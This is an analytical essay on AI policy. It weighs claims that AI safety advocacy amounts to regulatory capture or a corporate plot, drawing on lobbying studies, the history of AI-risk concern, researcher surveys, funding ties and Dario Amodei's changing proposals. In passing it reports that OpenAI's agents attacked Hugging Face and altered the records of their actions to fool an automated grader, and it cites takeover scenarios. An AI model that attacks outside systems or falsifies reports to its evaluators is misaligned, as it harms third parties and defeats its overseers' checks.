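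Companies also lobby through comments to federal agencies, which are public and so can be studied. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI matters, sent by companies, universities, campaign groups and others. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The finding is evidence against one kind of capture in one formal channel, but it does not cover private meetings, where a company can make its case without any citations.

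Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety technology to avoid oversight in two ways. First, a company can adopt a protective technique that puts its activities outside an existing law. Federated learning, for example, trains a model on users' own devices and sends back only the updates, so the company can argue that it never collected the personal data a privacy law covers. Second, a company can use its evaluations, alignment methods and open releases to persuade regulators to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls.

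Yew and Judge offer a legal and conceptual analysis and do not measure how often this happens. But OpenAI's conduct closely matches the second method. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government shield companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the government, and its suggestion to Newsom about SB 53 had the same form. A voluntary agreement, which the company could later leave, would have counted as compliance with a law.

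Companies can also use the claim that safety helps progress to argue against regulation, by saying that if safety is good for business, no law is needed to require it. Sacks suspects companies of using talk of safety to get regulation, but OpenAI's letters better fit Yew and Judge's suspicion that companies use it to avoid regulation.

### Whether the influence points to strict rules or weak ones

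Carpenter and Moss would want an accuser to show that industry acted on purpose, that policy moved its way, and that the public lost by it. The companies' letters and donations show that they acted on purpose in nearly every dispute here. It is harder to show that policy moved their way. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after most large developers opposed it, but his stated reason was that the bill judged models by size and ignored how people used them. The RAISE amendments moved towards what companies had asked for, but the ten-year freeze failed. Trump's order in December 2025 was a victory for the freeze's supporters, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

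The third point is hard to settle because people disagree about how dangerous AI is, but the AEGIS draft can be judged by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic wrote in its June framework that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Bores found the draft weaker than the framework, and weaker than existing state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. If he is right, Anthropic failed its own test of the public interest in a way that suited it. The bill is still a draft, however, and has not yet changed any policy.

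Moss and Carpenter's distinction between strong and weak capture helps explain why Calvin and Bullock reacted differently to the same text. Calvin thinks the country would be better off keeping the state laws than passing the bill, which would make the bill strong capture and a reason for Congress to reject it. Bullock thinks the bill is worth having but has gaps, which would make it weak capture at most, and the remedy is to fill them. Cimino's promised changes to preemption and the thresholds would bring the two positions closer.

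There is less evidence of regulatory capture through strict rules, but there are some signs of it. Some proposals and positions would be easy for the largest developers to accept but not for others, such as the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models, and an antitrust exemption if Congress wrote it loosely. None of these had become law when the AEGIS draft leaked. Over the same period, companies and investors openly fought SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with some success.

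The same law could also involve both kinds of capture. A federal act might set duties that Anthropic and OpenAI already meet, apply them to somewhat smaller companies that do not, and bar states from requiring more. Sacks would be right that such a law burdens newcomers, and Calvin that it requires too little of the leading companies.

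## Whether concern about AI risk is older than the companies and independent of them

Accelerationists who call AI safety a corporate strategy assume that the companies came before the concern about AI risk, or that the concern would fade without them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputed this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), published in October 2026. He argued that experts outside the big AI companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander has a side in the dispute, since in 2025 he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about losing control of AI, with Daniel Kokotajlo, whom he now cites in support of his argument.

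The charge Alexander was answering combines three questions: who first believed that AI could be catastrophic, who now pays for work on the subject, and who would gain from the currently proposed rules. A chronology can settle only the first. Someone could accept all of his history and still agree with Sacks that Anthropic's draft bill sets its compute threshold too low.

### Before there was an industry

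Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies modern computing, gave a lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" in Manchester in 1951. He expected thinking machines to surpass people quickly, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. His university had just received one of the first computers sold commercially, and there was no AI industry for him to promote.

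Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine that learns can find strategies its programmers did not foresee, and that it works faster than they can follow, so they may notice a problem too late to step in. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous draughts-playing program, replied in the same journal a few months later that machines have no will, and that any intentions they seem to have are the programmer's. Andreessen made nearly the same reply in 2023. Samuel worked for IBM, so the 1960 warning came from an academic and was disputed by someone in the computer industry.

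I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But he opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

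Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. Over the next few years he came to think that such a system would be dangerous unless someone worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, turned to that problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included badly programmed superintelligence in a 2002 survey of ways humanity might end. In 2003 he gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole Earth into a factory for them.

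Concern about AI risk is older than the AI companies. Turing gave his lecture in 1951, whereas DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, OpenAI in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

Concern about AI risk helped to produce the companies. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, ended his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence with a discussion of its dangers. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found a company that would take safety more seriously. These people thought AI was dangerous and concluded that they should be the ones to build it. A sceptic can no longer accuse them of inventing the danger to sell a product, but can still say that their belief happens to justify their business and that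 they have had every reason since to keep it.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

Alexander's best evidence about Amodei is a conversation of 27 October 2013 about the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute. Amodei and Holden Karnofsky both took part, and neither had an AI company to protect at the time. MIRI (2014) lists Amodei as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and Karnofsky as co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

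But Alexander goes too far when he writes that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. In Open Philanthropy's 2013 transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei spent much of his time doubting Yudkowsky's warnings. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, then fills the world with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He suggested that many "potentially world-ending AIs" would misunderstand the world in some cruder way and fail before they threatened anyone.

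Amodei also suggested that whether an AI is safe and whether it works might be correlated. Yudkowsky answered that the correlation ran in one direction, since a safe AI has to work, but an AI can work without being safe. They were arguing about the enabler claim years before any minister made it. If Amodei was right, engineers who want a good product will get much of the safety along the way, as his sister Daniela told WIRED twelve years later. If Yudkowsky was right, companies have no commercial reason to pay for the most important part of safety.

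The conversation shows that Amodei took the subject seriously when he had no financial stake in it, but was much calmer about it than he is now. A hostile reader could say that his alarm has grown with his stake in the industry. AI has also improved enormously since 2013, which would give anyone reason to be more alarmed, and the transcript isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

By 2016 some of the people raising the concern worked for AI companies. Amodei was at Google when he and five co-authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They set aside extreme scenarios, which they thought led to needless speculation, and described accidents that ordinary machine-learning systems might cause. One was "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no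 mess might close its eyes. Ten years later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also tried to fool their automated grader by altering the records of what they had done, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a column in The American Conservative that is hostile to Amodei. The 2016 paper is good evidence that the researchers had identified a real problem, but it does little to show that their concern was independent of the industry, which employed most of them.

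In 2017 Amodei, by then an OpenAI employee, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which competing developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy adviser. Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "How do we win?" Amodei was therefore asking rivals to restrain themselves together nine years before critics called the idea a cartel.

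### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander's main evidence for his claim about independent experts is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. Her team ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. They asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Counting three slightly different versions of the question together, 51 per cent of those who answered gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

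Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the survey's sample. The survey team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. They received 2,052 responses (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Of these, 1,489 answered a question about extinction. The leading companies now publish less at the six venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented, which is a strength for Alexander's purpose.

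The low response rate is a more serious weakness. In the extreme case where nobody who didn't reply would have given a probability of 10 per cent or more, the 51 per cent would shrink to about 4 per cent of everyone invited. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to give such an answer as those who did, the true figure would be about 27 per cent. We can't tell from the survey which of these figures is closest.

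Who answers a survey can change the results a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question. Before the event started, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers Grace's team surveyed in 2023. This problem is much smaller in a survey of a whole profession than in a poll of people who came to hear about extinction, but it can still affect the results.

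In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested the 2023 round for participation bias by comparing how readily different groups responded. Such tests can detect that, say, senior researchers ignored the invitation, but not that worried researchers were keener to answer than relaxed ones, because nobody knows the opinions of those who did not reply. The 2023 round also had a better response rate, 15 per cent by AI Impacts's count. The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5 to 10 per cent between the two rounds, though some of the rise could come from a different mix of respondents.

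The pollsters are not as independent as the people they polled. AI Impacts began as a project hosted by Yudkowsky's institute and has received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. This cannot have changed what a professor in Seoul typed into a form, but it may have affected what she was asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 round on these grounds, arguing that the framing of the extinction question was itself slanted and that the effective altruism movement's interest in such scenarios distracts from present harms. (Effective altruists try to use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and many of them have made AI a priority.)

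A separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers supports part of that objection. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about concerns, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that this study had a response rate of 4 per cent and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The two results are compatible in any case, because a researcher can think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still name misinformation first. In Grace's survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

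Grace's respondents also disagreed on a remedy. When asked what pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster than now, 34 per cent slower, and 29 per cent the current pace. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

Alexander claims that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, but the survey did not sample the companies separately, so it cannot compare the two groups. The insiders who speak publicly are also volunteers. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked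 at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about a half. Palisade admitted that it had found people through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers that they should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

The survey establishes only that hundreds of published researchers, most of whom don't work for the leading companies, think there is at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. That is enough to show that the belief doesn't depend on being paid by Anthropic.

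### People who spoke against their own interest

Some people have harmed their own interests, or at least risked doing so, by saying that AI is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Alexander quotes him as putting the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award, also began campaigning that year. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked for Google for a decade before he resigned. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, though it would be unfair to make much of that, because he held the same opinion before he started the company.

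Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this might cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat to his shares after it became public, but the refusal is still telling because he made it when he thought he might lose them.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about two months before it sold shares to the public. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Alexander estimates that he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. An employee who saw the talk of extinction as a way to raise the share price would have stayed until the sale.

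"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press to sound sensible. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported his complaint that both companies were downplaying the power of what they were building. Evan Hubinger, who still works on alignment at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If Coxon is right, the companies are understating the danger, not exaggerating it for profit.

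Coxon's critics have looked for someone backing him. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that a communications firm called DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon the day after he resigned, and that it had also worked with campaigners associated with MIRI. If so, Coxon or his allies planned the publicity. But people with a warning to give normally plan how to publicize it, and the arrangement would link him to the companies' fiercest critics rather than to Anthropic. Wilcox offers no evidence that Anthropic was involved.

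People who leave an AI company because they are bored, or because a rival offered more money, don't make the news, so we can't infer from a dozen alarmed departures that most people who leave are alarmed. Those who speak out may also have motives other than money, since a former insider with a frightening story can expect attention and perhaps a job at a non-profit. Giving up a fortune is good evidence that someone believes his own warning, though it doesn't show that the warning is correct.

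The sceptics also include people with no obvious stake, so independence from the companies doesn't predict which side an expert takes. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes two of them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction are too vague to disprove. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a virus that kills everyone. He compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where the order, temperature and environment must all be right.

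### Whether fear sells

The charge that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous differs from the charge of regulatory capture because it requires no law. The supposed reasoning is that a model clever enough to threaten humanity must be clever enough to handle a company's invoices, and that investors should pay accordingly.

The claim that warnings serve as advertising has some merit when a warning describes a particular skill. A developer that announces that its new model can find security flaws no human had noticed warns the public and also impresses banks' security departments. OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse brought the company far more attention than an ordinary release would have. It published the full model nine months later. Amodei was a senior researcher there at the time, and Alexander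 describes him as constantly insisting that their work was too dangerous to release.

Warning that AI might kill everyone gives a hospital no reason to buy it, and Gavin Baker has blamed such talk by Amodei for the public's dislike of AI. A company that only wanted to seem impressive could boast about capabilities without mentioning extinction, as most technology companies do. This is the best argument for Alexander's view that using extinction warnings as marketing would be a stupid plot.

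Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave the charge new force. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion, which Wilcox presents as the result of a years-long effort to amplify fears about AI and rig the industry's rules in its own favour. A listing gives executives a reason to say whatever raises the share price. But Amodei published his call to slow the most advanced AI in September, and telling prospective shareholders that the whole industry should grow more slowly does not obviously raise the price. It would do so only if investors thought the slowdown would hurt Anthropic's rivals more. So the marketing theory, applied to the listing, depends on the capture theory.

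Amodei's own defence is to list decisions that cost Anthropic money. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he cites strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Hot Air reprinted a less charitable reading of Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to which the company had missed its schedule and was passing off the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't easily refute that, which weakens Amodei's defence, because a voluntary sacrifice persuades people only if they know what the company would otherwise have done.

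### Money, marriage and evaluators

Critics have a stronger case when they ask who pays for AI safety work now. Hot Air claims that the organisations that might audit AI companies are all controlled in some way by Anthropic, its investors, its founders and their friends. The American Conservative makes the case more carefully, based on METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Several of the ties are public, and Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) disclosed one of the most awkward itself. When it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it stated that Karnofsky, by then its head, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario.

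| Alleged tie | What is on record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and works there | Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement in 2017; he left the funder in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025 | Whether he has any say over its grants now |
| Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic | Anthropic named him as an investor in 2021 | Whether he still stands to profit personally |
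| Jaan Tallinn, who funds safety groups, and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, led early funding rounds | Anthropic announced the rounds in 2021 and 2022; Bankman-Fried's bankrupt company sold its shares in 2024 | How much influence Tallinn has |
| Open Philanthropy funds METR | It gave money in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew | How much of METR's present budget comes from it |
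| Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it | The American Conservative puts the contract at $1 billion over five years | Whether the payment depends in any way on the findings |

The ties are real, but they fall well short of control. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its largest announced gift, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors with no special connection to Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has the most to lose from an investigator who secretly favours Anthropic. Mowshowitz reported that METR also criticised Anthropic in October, questioning the method behind its risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

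Critics can fairly reply that OpenAI had few alternatives. Hardly anyone outside the companies knows how to investigate a thousand misbehaving AI agents, and many of those who do have the same friends and donors. People in a small circle can share assumptions without anyone giving orders. This is James Kwak's "cultural capture" again, with a non-profit in place of the regulator, and it would be a problem even if there were nothing improper about any of the grants.

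Accenture is a large consulting firm with no roots in effective altruism, so its appointment weakens Hot Air's claim that only Anthropic's associates could do the job. But it raises an older worry that inspectors may go easy on whoever pays them. Amodei's November principles would allow evaluators to come directly from the government, which would deal with both problems if Congress paid for the evaluators.

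The financial ties are likely to grow. Amodei wrote in January that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Mowshowitz also mentions a 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund. If that means 5 per cent of the company, it was worth about $75 billion at the listing, many times what anyone has ever spent on AI safety research. Not all of this money will go to safety, but a field that once relied on small donations could come to depend on the share price of a company it is supposed to criticise. Journalists may face a milder version of this problem. Wilcox notes that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at the Guardian and other newsrooms.

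These funding ties don't change the history of the concern. Turing raised it decades before Open Philanthropy existed, and Hinton was already famous by the time it was founded. The ties do affect how much weight to give a particular evaluator's report or think tank's proposal. Readers should ask who funded each, as they would with a study paid for by a drug company. They should ask the same about studies paid for by investors who want no rules.

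### Who would gain from a slower frontier

The American Conservative's strongest argument is about the companies' finances, not family or philanthropy. It points out that the leading AI companies are losing money, largely because each must keep spending on new models to avoid falling behind the others. If they all slowed down together, they could cut spending without losing customers.

Suppose two companies each spend $40 billion a year on training, and customers choose whichever model is slightly better. If only one company cut its budget to $20 billion, it would lose its customers. If both made the same cut, they would stay level and save $20 billion each. Both would like such a deal, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. The column compares this to a plan that Gerard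 Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression, in which trade associations would manage competition among firms with at least 50 employees. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, the New Deal agency that let industries write their own codes of competition.

The argument works, and safety advocates make the same argument for pacing. They too say that no company dares to slow down alone, and that only an agreement or a law can let them all do it. The difference is what the companies would do with the time. The public would get something in return for slower progress if the companies spent the time making models safer, but only worse products if they just kept the savings.

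A cartel also has to keep outsiders from taking its customers. Oil producers who cut output lose sales to producers who don't, and a law that slowed only the leading American AI companies would likewise send business to their Chinese competitors. Hot Air itself reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's flagship on one index in November, and Chinese models are also much cheaper. Critics can't easily claim both that pacing would surrender the market to China and that it would protect Anthropic's profits, unless the plan also shuts out Chinese and open-weight models. Hot Air and The American Conservative both suspect that it does. The cartel accusation therefore depends on how a bill treats those models, which anyone can check in its text.

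Irving, the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, criticises the companies from the other side. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that they exaggerate the extent to which the race is purely a coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own. A company that wants to slow down loses least if a law also binds its rivals, so Amodei can sincerely want the industry to slow down and still prefer the way that hurts Anthropic least.

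## The charge that moderate safety arguments hide a demand to slow AI

Accelerationists had long suspected that "safety helps adoption" was only an argument for the public, and that the real goal was slower AI. Dario Amodei seemed to confirm this when, in September 2026, he asked the AI industry to slow down. Accelerationists are accusing people of dishonesty, so the evidence has to come from what particular people said, and in what order.

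### The castle and the test

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey tactic in "The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology" (2005), a paper attacking the way Michel Foucault, Richard Rorty and others argued. A motte was a mound with a tower that was easy to defend but miserable to live in. People lived in the bailey, the pleasant land around it, and ran to the tower when raiders came because the bailey was hard to defend. Similarly, a writer might claim that truth is a social invention. When someone objects, she says she only meant that people learn from one another what to count as true. Nobody disputes that, so the objector gives up, and she returns to her original claim.

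Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "All in All, Another Brick in the Motte" brought the idea to a much wider audience. His example was a believer who treats God as a supernatural creator but tells an atheist that God is just a name for the beauty and order of the universe. "Motte and bailey" became a common accusation in online arguments, and people often use it loosely.

To make the charge fairly, a critic has to show that the same speaker made both a bold claim and a modest one, retreated to the modest claim when challenged, and later returned to the bold one. If different people made the claims, they may simply disagree. If the speaker never retreated, they just hold both views, and if they never returned to the bold claim, they have conceded the point.

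People also settle for less than they want without deceiving anyone. A trade union that wants a 10 per cent rise may campaign for 4 per cent because it expects to win that much. This would be a motte-and-bailey only if the union denied wanting 10 per cent when asked, then demanded it the following month.

### The case for the charge

The charge starts from what many safety advocates believe about AI's dangers. An engineer who thought a bridge had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing would not be satisfied with a rule that its owner must publish a maintenance plan. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of human extinction from AI probably wants much more than a transparency law. She also has a reason to keep quiet about it, since legislators are more willing to hear about trust and adoption than about shutting down an industry. On this view, advocates say that safety helps adoption because that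 claim is easier to defend, but what they want is a licensing system, a cap on training compute, or a halt.

Some people in the safety movement think the charge is true of their own allies. Campaigners who want a halt have complained about advocates who privately agree with them but think a halt is infeasible. These advocates fear they would lose influence on smaller matters if they asked for one, so they choose their words tactically while avoiding outright falsehoods. The campaigners call this lying because it predictably leaves people with a false belief.

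Accelerationists usually make the accusation more briefly, as in Andreessen's complaint about a campaign "under varying names". In September Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging for regulation and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Vance was questioning the companies' motives and did not say they were hiding a demand to slow AI. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, from the Abundance Institute, instead calls the reaction to AI a panic, which is nearly the opposite charge, since people in a panic seldom hide what they want.

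Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, described the movement as a coalition that "seeks to slow the creation of AI". He also argued that its members had so far only sped AI up. If he is right, safety advocates did help AI progress, though in a way most of them would regret.

### What Amodei asked for, from 2023 to 2026

Amodei is the best person to test the charge on, because he has written a great deal and his demands have grown, though not steadily. In July 2023 he compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes in his *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, and said that new models should have to pass safety tests before release (Amodei, 2023). Two years later Anthropic was asking for much less.

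| Date | What he wanted the law to do | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Require new models to pass safety tests before release | Powerful machines can kill if badly designed or misused |
| 2025 | Require developers to disclose safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents | The form of the risks was unclear, and little else seemed possible |
| June 2026 | Require outside testing in four areas of risk, and let the government block a release | Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the cyber risks were real |
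| September 2026 | Require embedded evaluators, and help companies agree limits on speed | AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| November 2026 | Let regulators block training and internal use too, and impose a 60 to 90 day wait before a much more capable model helps build its successors | Everything was happening faster |

The two middle steps come closest to a motte-and-bailey. Amodei asked for compulsory testing in 2023, fell back to transparency while Washington was hostile to regulation, and returned to compulsory testing in 2026. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he appears to admit that in 2025 he was lobbying for less than he thought the danger required. He wrote of the transparency laws, export controls and data collection that Anthropic and others had promoted, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was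 possible."

Part of his explanation is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had the same trouble with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the effort. This is a reasonable argument for requiring transparency first, but it fits poorly with his 2023 testimony, when he thought legislators could already require tests.

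A motte-and-bailey deceives people because the speaker pretends that the modest claim was all he ever meant, and the confession contains no such denial. In "The Adolescence of Technology", which Frazier reviewed in January 2026, Amodei asked for limited rules while the evidence came in, but also saw a decent chance that much more significant action would be needed. Anthropic had gone further in 2023, when it publicly promised to pause scaling if its safety procedures fell behind. Bernie Sanders quoted that promise back at the company in August 2026, in a letter that thezvi reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anyone could therefore have found out that Anthropic might one day favour slowing down.

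Amodei also announced each change as he made it. In June he wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency, and suggested modelling the new rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. In the same essay he warned that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter treatment. Axios reported this warning in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so it was not hidden.

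Amodei then wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, "since roughly this summer", and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

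Both events came after most of his earlier statements, which is consistent with their having changed his mind. But the first was less of a surprise than he implied. In January he had already written that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and that models might be able to build their successors on their own within a year or two. He did not ask for a slowdown until the problem arrived. Waiting is consistent with his January rule of acting on stronger evidence, although a critic could say he should have told legislators in advance what he would ask for, since he expected the problem.

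He also had to explain why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for one. He thinks a pause "made little sense" then because the models were too weak to learn from, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what goes wrong, and that if slowing down gave them an extra year or two, they could use it to make AI much safer. His case for slowing therefore depends on how the companies use the time, and he lists work they should do.

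If the charge were true, we would also expect bolder demands in private than in public. Anthropic did lobby for something different from what it said publicly, but its private position was milder. The AEGIS draft, the main private text to come out, was weaker than Anthropic's public framework and would have overridden many state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was writing that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

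### How much slowing he wants

Once Amodei had publicly asked for a slowdown, his critics no longer needed to infer that he wanted one. David Sacks changed his argument accordingly. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that if their unreleased models were really dangerous, they should slow down themselves, without seeking special treatment from regulators. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported him saying that if they wanted to avoid building superintelligence, the easiest way was to agree between themselves not to.

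The remaining suspicion is that "pacing" is a polite word for a halt. Amodei denied this in September, and again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman, who supported the September essay, also said pacing did not mean stopping.

The proposals fit these denials fairly well. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under the November principles, regulators would hold back a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei has not proposed particular thresholds. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the idea as checkpoints rather than an open-ended pause. Of the three demands that accelerationists suspect, Amodei openly supports something close to licensing, prefers this approach to compute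 caps, and rejects a halt. A strict regulator could still turn checkpoints into a halt by never accepting that a model was safe enough, so the effect depends heavily on who sets the thresholds.

The 60 to 90 day wait is easier to measure. According to ot.gr (2026), a Greek business site, Amodei compared it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Regulators could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version.

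Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days absurdly short. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half, near the low end of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The actual delay would be shorter because the company could continue other research during each wait.

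Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In September he thought Amodei was proposing 50 km/h. After the November essay he thought 85 was closer, and he wants the car to stop. TechRadar made a similar complaint in September, when no company backing the idea had named a model it would delay as a result. Anthropic has since put off training its next model by at least six weeks. These critics accuse Amodei of using a bold slogan for modest plans, while accelerationists accuse moderates of hiding a demand to slow AI.

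### "Progress" and the staff letter

Another idea in Shackel's 2005 paper fits some safety arguments better. He described ambiguous statements that have a dull but true meaning and an exciting but false one, where the true meaning makes the false one seem plausible. "Safety helps progress" can be such a statement. If "progress" means that more hospitals use AI, testing may well help. If it means that models become more capable sooner, a rule that delays training will not help, at least in the short run. A minister can intend the first meaning while investors in the audience understand the second.

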